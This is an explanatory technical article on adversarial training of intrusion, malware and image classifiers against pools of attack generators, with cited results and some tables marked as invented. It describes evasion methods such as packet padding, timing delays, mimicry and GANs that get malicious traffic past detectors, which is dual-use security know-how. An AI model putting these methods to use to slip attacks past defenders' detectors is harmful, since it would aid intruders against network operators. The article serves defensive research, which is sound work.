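# Adversarial training against a finite pool of attack generators: worst-case selection and coverage

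## Adversarial training and the step from open search to a fixed list of attacks

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as an image or a record of network traffic, and assigns it one of a small number of labels. It learns from correctly labeled examples. An adversarial example is an input altered to make the classifier assign the wrong label. In adversarial training, the developer produces adversarial examples while the classifier is still learning, attaches the correct labels and trains the classifier on them.

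Ideally, the developer would search every alteration an attacker could make to an input and train the model on the worst one. A more modest approach fixes a list, or pool, of attack generators in advance. An attack generator is a procedure that alters an input to try to make the model misclassify it. At each training step, the developer runs the generators and trains the model on the output it handles worst.

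### A detector and a flow that evades it

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) monitors network traffic for attacks. Many older systems compare traffic with signatures of known attacks. Signatures go out of date as attackers change their methods, and *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari et al., 2024) gives the burden of constantly updating them as one reason for the move to machine learning.

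A machine-learning NIDS usually works on summaries of traffic. Software groups the packets of one connection into a flow and computes features from it, such as its duration, the number of packets and the bytes sent in each direction. NSL-KDD, a widely used but dated collection of labelled traffic records, has 41 features per record. The detector uses the features to compute a score between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that the flow is malicious. It then compares the score with a threshold to label the flow 0 (benign) or 1 (malicious).

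Suppose a compromised office computer sends stolen files to an outside server in a flow that lasts 2 seconds and contains 40 packets and 50,000 bytes. The detector outputs 0.97 as the probability that the flow is malicious. Developers measure the error with a loss, commonly the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Here the loss is −ln 0.97, or about 0.03. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over the training examples.

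Now the attacker adds empty packets and stretches the transfer to 30 seconds. The files still arrive, but the score drops to 0.30, below a threshold of 0.5, and the loss rises to about 1.20. This is an evasion attack: the attacker changes the input to a finished classifier. (A poisoning attack corrupts the training data instead.)

Some changes would defeat the attacker's purpose. Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that a sender can raise the byte count with null packets, but changing the protocol from TCP to UDP can break the transmission. The allowed set of a flow contains all the altered versions that an attacker could use.

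How well an attacker can search that set depends on access to the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and training data, and can calculate how the loss responds to a small change in each feature. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. They can still train a substitute model and attack that, and the resulting inputs often fool the real model too. Defenders always have white-box access to their own detectors, so they can train on attacks that an outsider could not run directly.

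### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a single optimisation problem, in a form that robust optimisation had used for decades. With $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label, $L$ for the loss and $A(x)$ for the allowed set, it reads

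$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed version of a flow with the highest loss. The expectation averages that worst loss over all the traffic the detector will face, and this average is the true robust risk. The minimum outside is the defender's problem of finding parameters that keep the average low. Training alternates between an inner loop, which looks for the highest-loss version of a flow under the current model, and an outer loop, which updates the model on that version.

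Mądry and colleagues drew a guarantee from this formula. If the worst loss for a flow is small enough, no allowed version of that flow can evade the detector, whatever method the attacker uses. The guarantee depends on the actual maximum, so a search that stops at a lower value does not provide it.

### Why the inner maximum is out of reach

Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function of its input, and its extremes are easy to find. But 300 units have up to $2^{300}$ such patterns, each with its own region of inputs, and the loss can peak separately in many of these regions. An algorithm that climbs from one starting point stops at a nearby peak and has no evidence that this peak is the highest.

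Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, proved that finding the worst input for a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no efficient general algorithm exists unless P = NP. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) addresses the closely related problem of finding the smallest change that produces an error. It proves that, for one common measure of size, even an approximate answer within a factor of roughly ln *n* is hard to guarantee for a network of *n* neurons.

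In practice, exact methods work on small networks, but slowly. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) cites a running time of several hours for a single example on a network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons, using a solver called Reluplex. Later solvers can handle medium-sized networks, but their running times vary greatly with how the network was trained. Adversarial training needs the inner maximum for every example on every pass through the data, so exact methods that take hours per example are too slow for it.

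Discrete inputs are no easier to search. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) represented a Windows program by 22,761 yes-or-no features, one for each system function it might call, and let the attacker add calls but not remove them. A program that calls 100 of these functions has $2^{22{,}661}$ allowed versions.

Mądry and colleagues argued from experiment that the difficulty matters less than the theory suggests. They took individual images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, and started a gradient-based search from 100,000 random points around each image. The searches ended at many different peaks with similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist.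 Sinha and colleagues stressed that such searches may miss worst cases.

Any attack returns some member of the allowed set, so the loss it reaches is at most the true maximum. A low loss during training may therefore reflect a robust model or a weak attack, and the training curve alone does not distinguish them.

### The main attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step, moving every feature by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

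$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

This step gives the exact worst case within the limit $\varepsilon$ for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, but only an approximation for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated smaller steps and moves the result back to the nearest point of the permitted region after each one.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) calculates how strongly each feature affects the model's output and changes the most influential ones. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses gradients to look for the smallest change that still causes a misclassification, and has versions for three measures of size. Mimicry makes a malicious input resemble a benign one. For example, the stolen-file flow might take on the packet sizes and timing of a video call. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and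 colleagues, 2020) lists mimicry among malware evasion techniques.

Some generators are neural networks. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces altered flows and a second learns to tell them from genuine traffic. Training alternates between the two, and afterwards the first can produce an altered flow in one pass. Query-based black-box search, which needs no gradients, submits variants to a detector, keeps those that score as more benign, and varies them again. Alhajjar and colleagues did this with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the best variants.

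No attack in their tests was the most damaging to every detector. On NSL-KDD, the genetic algorithm got 97.2% of malicious records past a linear discriminant classifier, and the GAN got 55.2% past. Against a gradient-boosting classifier the order reversed, with 6.5% for the genetic algorithm and 66.0% for the GAN. The genetic algorithm had searched against a separate group of four models, so part of the difference may come from how well its results transferred. Still, the comparison supports choosing the attack by its effect on the model being trained.

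### From one attack to several

Researchers had trained on adversarial examples before FGSM, but searching for each example was too slow for extensive use. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with FGSM, their one-step method, and gave equal weight to the loss on clean and altered images. On MNIST, the error rate against FGSM, the same attack used in training, fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Mądry and colleagues then found that, when the permitted change was large, networks trained on FGSM examples had no robustness to PGD because they had fitted the narrow set of altered inputs that FGSM produces. Networks trained on PGD examples were more robust. Under the strongest PGD attack in the 2017 tests, their accuracy was 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR10.

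Wong and Rice (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that one-step FGSM training can match multi-step PGD training if each search begins at a random point near the original input. They suggested that earlier attempts at one-step training may have failed through "catastrophic overfitting", in which the model keeps its resistance to FGSM but loses its resistance to stronger attacks.

A better search for attacks does not help against kinds of change outside the search. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR10 model on attacks that alter every pixel slightly. The model classified 71.0% of images correctly under those attacks, but 16.4% when the attacker could also choose a second type, which limits the total change to the image and so permits large changes to a few pixels. A model trained on the stronger of the two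 attacks for each image reached 61.1% on the same test.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues had met the same problem a year earlier in security research. They applied the min-max objective to malware detection, using 19,000 malicious and 19,000 benign Windows programs. They altered only the malicious ones, since developers of benign programs have no reason to make them look malicious. They used five attacks, four of which adapt gradient methods to yes-or-no features. dFGSM takes repeated FGSM steps and rounds the result at a fixed threshold, while rFGSM rounds at random thresholds. Bit gradient ascent (BGA) can switch on several features in a step, and bit coordinate ascent (BCA) changes one. The fifth attack, by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, raises the network's output for "benign" instead of the loss. Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained one model against each attack and then tested every model against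 all five. The table gives the percentage of malicious test programs that evaded detection.

| Attack used in training | Unaltered malware | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Grosse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| dFGSM | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| rFGSM | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| BGA | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
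| BCA | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
| Grosse | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

A developer who tested the BCA-trained model only against BCA would report 7.9% evasion, slightly better than the undefended model's result on unaltered malware. Against dFGSM or rFGSM, the same model misses 99.5% of malware. The model trained on rFGSM did far better on the four gradient attacks, with 5.9 to 7.0% evasion, but 35.0% of malware evaded it under the Grosse attack. Training on rFGSM also raised false alarms from 8.2% to 11.8% of benign programs.

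Al-Dujaili and colleagues attributed much of the difference to the variety of training samples. Training with rFGSM showed the network about four times as many distinct malicious samples as ordinary training, while BCA added almost none. But variety and robustness were only loosely related. BGA produced more distinct samples than dFGSM, yet the BGA-trained model did worse against dFGSM (39.6%) than the dFGSM-trained model did against any of the other three gradient attacks. Because each row reports a single trained model, we can't tell from these figures how much variety alone contributes. The experiment also didn't include a model trained on all five attacks together.

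*Investigating Resistance of Deep Learning-based IDS against Adversaries using min-max Optimization* applied the same formulation to intrusion detection in 2019. It cited that malware framework and noted that little such work existed.

### The pool objective

Training on several attacks changes the inner problem. Write $G_1, \dots, G_K$ for the $K$ generators in the pool. The developer now solves

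$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{k = 1, \dots, K} L\big(\theta, G_k(x), y\big)\Big].$$

Tramèr and Boneh used this form for their "max" strategy. They also used an "avg" strategy, which trains on all the outputs with equal weight. The expectation in this form is the pool risk, which is the expected loss when the attacker can use only the listed generators and picks the one that causes the highest loss for each input.

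Suppose the pool has three generators that modify the stolen-file flow. One pads the packets and lowers the detector's score to 0.67, a second slows the transfer and lowers it to 0.30, and a third adds a few empty packets and leaves it at 0.90. The losses are about 0.40, 1.20 and 0.11, so the model trains on the slowed flow. Even if splitting the transfer across several connections would lower the score to 0.10, with a loss of 2.30, the model doesn't train on that version because no generator in the pool produces it.

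The maximum over the list can be found exactly by comparing only $K$ losses, but it covers at most $K$ altered versions of each flow, far fewer than the allowed set contains.

Comparing the candidates takes little computation, but producing them still requires running every generator, and Tramèr and Boneh note that the computation grows in proportion to the number of attack types. The list of generators is fixed, but a generator such as PGD uses the current model, so its output for the same flow changes as training proceeds.

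Mądry and colleagues had already described training against multiple adversaries as a more exhaustive approximation of the inner maximum. The closeness of that approximation depends on which attacks are on the list. Li and colleagues similarly concluded in their survey of malware detection that adversarial training is only as effective as the defender's ability to identify the most powerful attack. With a pool, the defender does most of this before training starts, when choosing which generators to include.

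## What the pool contains

A pool can hold fixed changes, attack algorithms and neural networks, and the number of different altered flows it can produce depends on which it holds. Suppose a defender has 100,000 malicious flows and a pool of five members. If every member is a fixed change, such as adding ten empty packets, training can use at most 500,000 altered flows, all of which the defender could compute in advance. If the members are algorithms such as PGD, each can produce new flows whenever the model changes, so 50 passes through the data could yield up to 25 million. A generator network that takes random numbers as part of its input can return a new version of the same flow on every call, even when its parameters are fixed. The number of versions then has no practical limit, though they may all be similar.

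### Fixed changes and stored examples

A fixed transformation applies the same rule to every flow. A stored example is the saved output of an attack the defender ran once, usually against another model. In both cases, the model in training does not influence the attack. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues built their method on this property in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017).

One-step adversarial training, in which the attack follows the model's own gradient, needed repair because it can reduce the loss on these attacks without making the model robust to small changes in general. The loss surface can instead become sharply curved around each training image, so that the gradient points in a poor direction and the attack produces a weak change.

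Tramèr and colleagues found the second outcome in an Inception v3 image classifier from earlier work, which had been adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack found on an ordinary Inception v3, but 7% on the adversarially trained version. That version misclassified 26.6% of images under the one-step attack, but 64.8% when a small random step came first. It also misclassified 36.3% of images altered to fool Inception v4, a different, undefended classifier, so an attacker without access to the model did better than one using the one-step attack alone.

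Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its gradients from a few ordinary classifiers that have finished training and been frozen. For each batch of images, the program randomly picks either a frozen classifier or the model in training as the source. It uses the source's gradient to alter half of the images, keeps their correct labels, and updates the model on the whole batch. When the source is a frozen classifier, nothing the model learns can weaken the attack. Because the model in training is also a source, the pool is partly stored and partly rerun.

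For testing, Tramèr and colleagues crafted 20 attacks on held-out classifiers. The table gives error rates in percent, with the last column showing the most damaging of the 20 attacks.

| Model and training | Unaltered images | One-step attack on the model itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3, one-step adversarial | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
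| Inception v3, ensemble with two frozen models | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three frozen models | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step adversarial | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two frozen models | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

Adding a third frozen model lowered the worst transferred error by only 0.6 points. It also cut the share of batches with attacks generated from Inception v3 itself from a third to a quarter, and the error rate under those attacks rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit came from generating attacks separately from the model being trained, and that extra variety added little. The method gave no protection against an attacker with access to the model who used several steps or a random start.

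The Inception ResNet v2 version came first among 70 submissions in the first round of a 2017 competition on defences, where the attackers had no access to it. Attacks then became better at transferring between models. In a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reported that the best attack at the time cut the accuracy of their most robust ImageNet model to 22%, and that multi-step adversarial training had superseded their method. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that its strongest combination of techniques fooled the three released models 83.5 to 92.5% of the time. Guo, Wan and colleagues crafted those attacks on Inception v3, which had been a frozen source for all three models, and Inception v4, one of the test sources in 2017. Neither source model was new, so the improvement probably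 comes from the attack algorithms.

### Attacks rerun on the current model

PGD and the five malware attacks of Al-Dujaili and colleagues run again at every training step, against the model as it then stands. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, describe a pool of $K$ such attacks by giving each its own permitted region $\mathcal{X}_i$. One region might limit the change to each pixel and another the total change to the image. For an input $x$ with label $y$, member $i$ looks for

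$$F_i(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{X}_i} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

The largest of $F_1, \dots, F_K$ is the worst loss anywhere in the $K$ regions combined. Although the number of regions is finite, they contain infinitely many altered inputs. A pool of perfect searches would cover them all, but a real search returns one point from its region, which may not have the highest loss there.

A rerun attack can adapt as the detector is trained. If padding stops working, the search can move on to other features. But the gradient-based attacks in the pool all depend on the same gradient, so a misleading gradient can weaken several of them at once. A query-based search or a stored attack doesn't depend on that gradient, which is a reason to include one even if it is weaker on average.

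Rerunning an attack may also produce many similar outputs. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) argues that PGD often pushes inputs in similar directions until they reach the edge of the permitted region, so the attacks are similar from one training iteration to the next.

### Generator networks

A generator network learns in advance how to alter inputs, so it doesn't have to run a new search for each one. Baluja and Fischer (2017) suggested mixing the outputs of such networks into training batches in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, and expected them to supply more variety than the attacks used at the time.

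In *IDSGAN*, Lin, Shi and Xue (2018) built a GAN that gets malicious traffic records past a detector. Its generator takes a malicious NSL-KDD record, with the 41 features scaled between 0 and 1, and nine random numbers. It returns a new record of the same length. The program clips out-of-range values and rounds modifiable binary features to 0 or 1.

Some features must keep their original values for the attack to work. The four groups of NSL-KDD features describe the connection itself, its content, related traffic in the past two seconds, and related traffic in the past 100 connections. For a denial-of-service (DoS) attack, which floods a target with traffic, Lin and colleagues let the generator change only the content group and the group covering the past 100 connections. For attacks that break into a machine or gain administrator rights on it, they let the generator change the two groups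 on related traffic. They worked on records rather than packets, so their results don't show whether anyone could send the resulting traffic.

The detector is a black box that returns only labels, which gives the generator no gradient to follow. A second network, the discriminator, provides one by imitating the detector. In an ordinary GAN the discriminator learns which records are genuine, but in IDSGAN it learns which records the detector calls malicious. Write $M$ for a malicious record, $N$ for the random numbers, $G$ for the generator and $D(s)$ for the discriminator's score for a record $s$. Training alternates between lowering these two losses:

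$$L_G = \mathbb{E}\big[D(G(M,N))\big], \qquad L_D = \mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled benign}}[D(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled malicious}}[D(s)].$$

The detector provides the labels in $L_D$. Reducing $L_D$ raises the discriminator's score for records that the detector flags and lowers it for the rest. Reducing $L_G$ moves the generator toward records with low scores. After each round, the detector labels the new records, and the discriminator adjusts to them.

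Lin and colleagues tested seven types of detector. These caught 73.3 to 84.9% of unaltered DoS records, but at most 1.6% after the generator had altered them. For break-ins and administrator-rights attacks combined, detection fell to at most 0.7%, but this drop is less informative because the detectors had caught only 0.6 to 12.7% of the unaltered records. When Lin and colleagues also locked 12 of the features that the generator had been free to change, a nearest-neighbour detector caught 71.0% of the altered DoS records, while a naive Bayes detector caught only 0.6%. The same generator design can therefore be a strong or a weak member of the pool, depending on the detector and on the features it may change.

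Each IDSGAN generator handles one category of attack, so a defender needs several generators to cover several categories. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) modifies this design by training the generator against a vote among three pretrained detectors, which is meant to be harder to fool than a single detector.

A finished generator can join the pool frozen, or it can keep training alongside the defender. A frozen generator takes little compute to run, but it can't adapt when the detector learns to recognise its outputs. A jointly trained generator can adapt, though Tramèr and colleagues warned that either network may overpower the other. The quality of a generator is also hard to predict. According to *Assessing adversarial training effect on IDSs and GANs*, GAN attackers on intrusion detectors are either very good or poor, with almost nothing in between, and the resources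 spent on training affect which outcome is more likely. A defender should test a new generator on an undefended detector before adding it to the pool.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Many*, tried to make one generator useful against many models. They trained it against an image classifier whose parameters they reset to random values at the start of every pass through the data, so the generator could not specialise in one classifier's weaknesses. They then froze the generator and used it to train a new classifier. On CIFAR10, the new classifier's accuracy under PGD was 48.8%, compared with 0.4% for ordinary training and 13.7% for the best of the other data-augmentation methods they tested. Part of the gain may come from softened labels, which train a classifier to be slightly less than fully confident. Softened labels alone raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy under attack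 from 4.6% to 16.7%, and that of a classifier trained with random image edits from 6.4% to 43.5%.

Some designs with several generators are not meant for evasion. *A Comprehensive Survey on Network Traffic Synthesis* (2025) describes one that produces synthetic traffic using several generators, a discriminator and a classifier at each node of a network.

### Mode collapse

A generator that can produce endless outputs may still produce only one kind of attack. In mode collapse, its outputs follow one or a few patterns and depend little on the rest of its input. The IDSGAN loss $L_G$ allows this because it measures only the average score, so a generator that finds one low-scoring setting of the changeable features can apply it to every record. The nine random numbers make variety possible, but the loss doesn't reward it.

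*An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* (2021) reports a case in which a generator wrote dialogue replies that a classifier had to recognise as machine-made. The generator found a pattern that fooled the classifier in most conversations, whatever the other speaker had said. The resulting examples were so similar that training on them was inefficient and left the classifier less robust.

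A collapsed traffic generator might give 100,000 flows the same unusual connection history. A detector could learn to flag that history and remain just as vulnerable to attacks that use padding or delays. In the pool, this generator would cover little more than a single fixed transformation.

One remedy adds a reward for variety to the generator's loss. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018) uses

$$L = L_{\text{fool}} + \lambda L_{\text{div}}, \qquad L_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{i \neq j} d\big(f(x+v_i),\, f(x+v_j)\big).$$

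Here $L_{\text{fool}}$ falls as the attack succeeds more often, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are two changes from the same batch. The function $f$ gives the classifier's internal representation of an altered image, $d$ measures the distance between two representations, and $\lambda$ is the weight on variety. Identical changes have zero distance between them, so they get no reward for variety. *NAG* (2017) has a similar term and gives it the same weight as the fooling loss.

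These terms reward outputs that look different to the classifier, but such outputs may not require different defences. In the malware experiment by Al-Dujaili and colleagues, training against the attack with more distinct samples did not always produce the more robust model.

### Redundant members and the cross-attack table

A generator is redundant if training on the rest of the pool already protects against it. Two generators can use quite different methods and still be redundant because they exploit the same weakness. A cross-attack table shows this redundancy. To build one, the defender trains one detector on each generator and tests every detector against every generator.

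The pool contains five attack generators. Three pad packets, one by a fixed amount, one by following the detector's gradient and one with a GAN. The other two change the timing, one with a fixed delay and one by mimicking benign traffic. The numbers below are invented, and each is the percentage of malicious flows that evade detection.

| Generator used in training | Fixed padding | Gradient padding | GAN padding | Fixed delay | Mimicked timing |
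|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 88 | 81 | 58 | 74 |
| Fixed padding | 4 | 19 | 14 | 55 | 72 |
| Gradient padding | 5 | 7 | 8 | 54 | 70 |
| GAN padding | 5 | 12 | 6 | 57 | 71 |
| Fixed delay | 60 | 86 | 79 | 3 | 16 |
| Mimicked timing | 59 | 85 | 78 | 4 | 6 |

The five generators fall into two groups, three based on padding and two on timing. Training on any one padding generator reduces evasion by all three but barely affects evasion by the timing generators, and training on a timing generator likewise helps only against the timing group. Protection within each group is uneven. A detector trained on fixed padding still misses 19% of flows under gradient padding, while one trained on gradient padding misses only 5% under fixed padding. A defender who can train against only two generators should therefore choose gradient padding and mimicked timing.

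A defender can estimate the benefit of adding a member to the pool by comparing its evasion rate against the current detector with the rate that remains after training on it. For example, if the pool contains only gradient padding, GAN padding evades detection 8% of the time. A detector trained on GAN padding still misses 6%, so adding it could lower its evasion rate by about two points. For mimicked timing, the rates are 70% and 6%, a possible reduction of 64 points. These are estimates because a detector trained on both members may do worse on each than a detector trained on that member alone. The defender still has to train on the combined pool and check the other columns and the false alarms.

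In the malware experiment by Al-Dujaili and colleagues, the Grosse attack was the only one that often evaded the rFGSM-trained model. By the same reasoning, a defender who started from rFGSM would add the Grosse attack first.

Single-generator rows can miss cases where two members together protect against a third but neither does alone. A leave-one-out test addresses this by training on the full pool minus one member. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applied it to detectors of computer-generated faces. After training without an attack that alters an image's frequencies, attacks succeeded 64.1% and 66.2% of the time in two tests on images from a different dataset, more often than after training on the full pool. Training on the two remaining attacks, PGD and FGSM, therefore did not make the frequency attack redundant. Even the most varied pool left success rates above 50% in some tests.

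### The cost of a training step

Training on the worst of $K$ outputs (the max rule) requires producing and comparing all $K$ for each flow. To compare roughly how much compute each kind of pool member needs, we count a forward pass through the detector as one unit and a backward pass, which computes gradients, as two. We assume that a generator network is as large as the detector and learns directly from the detector's gradient, and that a rerun attack takes ten steps.

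| Kind of member | Forward passes per flow for K members | For K = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored example or fixed transformation | K + 3 | 8 |
| Frozen generator network | 2K + 3 | 13 |
| Generator network trained alongside | 6K + 3 | 33 |
| Ten-step attack rerun on the detector | 31K + 3 | 158 |

The 3 in each formula is the detector's own update. Stored examples need only a comparison during training, but the defender has to compute and store them beforehand. For 100,000 records with 41 features and five stored attacks, that is about 20 million numbers, or roughly 80 megabytes. Ensemble adversarial training doesn't need the comparison, because it picks its source at random. With stored gradients from $n-1$ frozen models, only one batch in $n$ on average needs a new attack.

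Rerun attacks account for most of the computation a large pool requires. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, tried to avoid this by training a single generator whose noise improves robustness to several types of attack. A simpler way to reduce computation is to remove redundant members. With ten-step attacks, cutting the pool from five members to two lowers the count from 158 to 65. Identifying the redundant members requires a separate training run for each row of the cross-attack table, so a defender may prefer to build the table using a smaller detector or a sample of the data.

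## Selecting the strongest attack for each example

The max rule implements the pool objective by training on the most damaging version of each malicious flow. Most of the evidence on this rule comes from image classifiers, where researchers have compared it with the average rule and with several variants that need less computation.

### The max rule as an algorithm

With a pool of $K$ generators, training repeats these steps:

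1. Draw a batch of labelled flows from the training data.
2. Run all $K$ generators on each malicious flow, using the current model wherever a generator needs gradients or scores.
3. Pass the $K$ altered versions through the model and compute the loss of each.
4. For each flow, keep the version with the highest loss and discard the rest.
5. Update the model with one gradient step on the kept versions and the batch's benign flows.

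The average rule differs only in step 4, where it keeps all $K$ versions and gives each a weight of $1/K$.

Step 5 uses only the gradient of the version with the highest loss. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, justify this with Danskin's theorem (1967). Under the theorem, the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point that attains it, so the program can find the worst version first and then treat it as fixed. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a search such as PGD, which only approximates the maximum. With a list of stored versions, the program finds the maximum exactly, and the result holds whenever one version has a strictly higher loss than the others.

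### Loss or success, and how often to choose

A developer could rank the versions by loss or by whether they succeed. For a detector with two labels, the rankings agree. The loss on a malicious flow rises as the detector's score falls, so if any version evades detection, the one with the highest loss does. With ten labels, the rankings can disagree. A classifier might assign 0.40 to the correct label and 0.30 to the next most likely one for one altered image, so its answer is correct and the loss is 0.92. For another, it might assign 0.45 to the correct label and 0.50 to a wrong one, so its answer is wrong but the loss is 0.80. The max rule would train on the first image, even though the classifier still gets it right.

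Selecting by success gives no way to rank two versions that both evade the model, or to find the one that came closest when none does. Tramèr and Boneh defined risk by success, as the share of misclassified inputs, but picked training examples by loss.

The developer also decides how often to choose a generator. Per-example selection picks one for each flow, per-batch selection picks the one with the highest average loss over a batch, and whole-dataset selection picks one for a full pass through the data. The table shows invented losses for four malicious flows under generators A, B and C.

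| Flow | A | B | C | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.0 (A) |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 (B) |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 (C) |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 (A) |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.625 |

The best single generator averages 0.9 (A and B tie), the average rule gives about 0.88, and per-example selection gives 1.625. This order is no accident. For $m$ flows, with $L_{ik}$ for the loss of flow $i$ under generator $k$,

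$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} L_{ik}\;\le\;\max_k \frac{1}{m}\sum_i L_{ik}\;\le\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \max_k L_{ik}.$$

The left inequality holds because a mean can't exceed its largest term. The right one holds because an attacker who chooses a generator for each flow could choose the same one every time.

At a threshold of 0.5, a flow evades detection when its loss is above 0.69. Each generator alone gets two of the four flows past the detector, an evasion rate of 50%. An attacker who can choose a generator for each flow gets all four past, so the union evasion rate, the share of malicious flows that evade under at least one generator, is 100%.

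If a developer selects A for the whole dataset, flows 2 and 3 have losses of only 0.2 and 0.3, so training barely changes how the model treats them, and B and C still get them past the model. Selecting per batch helps somewhat. If flows 1 and 4 form one batch and flows 2 and 3 another, A has the highest average loss in the first (1.55) and B in the second (1.15), for an overall average of 1.35. Flow 3 is then trained on B, where its loss is 0.5, although its loss under C is 1.6. Larger batches make the result closer to selecting one attack for the whole dataset.

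The average rule includes every damaging version but dilutes its loss with the smaller losses of other versions. Flows 1 to 3 have six losses of 0.5 or less. If training cut all six to zero, the average would fall from 0.88 to 0.70, and all four flows would still evade detection.

Per-example selection loses information too. On flow 4, it trains on A's version, at 1.1, and discards C's, at 1.0, which also evades. An update that stops A's version from evading may not stop C's until a later pass. Tramèr and Boneh's average rule keeps such near-ties.

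The appropriate signal depends on the attacker. According to *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022), the average rule fits an attacker who picks an attack type at random, and the max rule fits one who picks the best. An intruder who can try several attacks is closer to the second. The paper also proposes weights that adapt during training.

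### How the two rules compared in 2019

Each attack in the image experiments may make any change whose size, measured by a given norm, is within a fixed radius. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Researchers report union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack in the test.

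In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR10 test with $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, the max rule had a union accuracy of 61.1%, compared with 59.4% for the average rule. When they paired $\ell_\infty$ attacks with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels, the max rule scored 65.7% and the average rule 65.2%. On MNIST, the same pairing gave 83.8% and 82.9%.

These gaps are small. Each score comes from 1,000 test images, so a score near 65% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The gaps are at least in the direction theory predicts, and on the CIFAR10 rotation test the average rule had slightly higher average accuracy across the two attacks, 73.0% to 72.4%.

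Models trained on $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_1$ alone reached at least 66.2% accuracy under their own attack. A single model with no trade-off between the two could therefore have had a union accuracy of 66.2%, but both rules fell short of this.

Tramèr and Boneh used a simple artificial task to prove that some trade-offs are unavoidable. Each example has one strong feature that usually equals the label, +1 or −1, and many weak features that are only slightly correlated with it. An $\ell_1$ attack of size 2 can reverse the strong feature. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can shift every weak feature a little and reverse their combined evidence. A classifier can resist either attack by relying on the features that attack can't reverse, but every classifier averages at least 50% error over the two attacks, no better than always giving the same answer. Real data are much less tidy, so the proof doesn't establish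 how large such conflicts are in practice.

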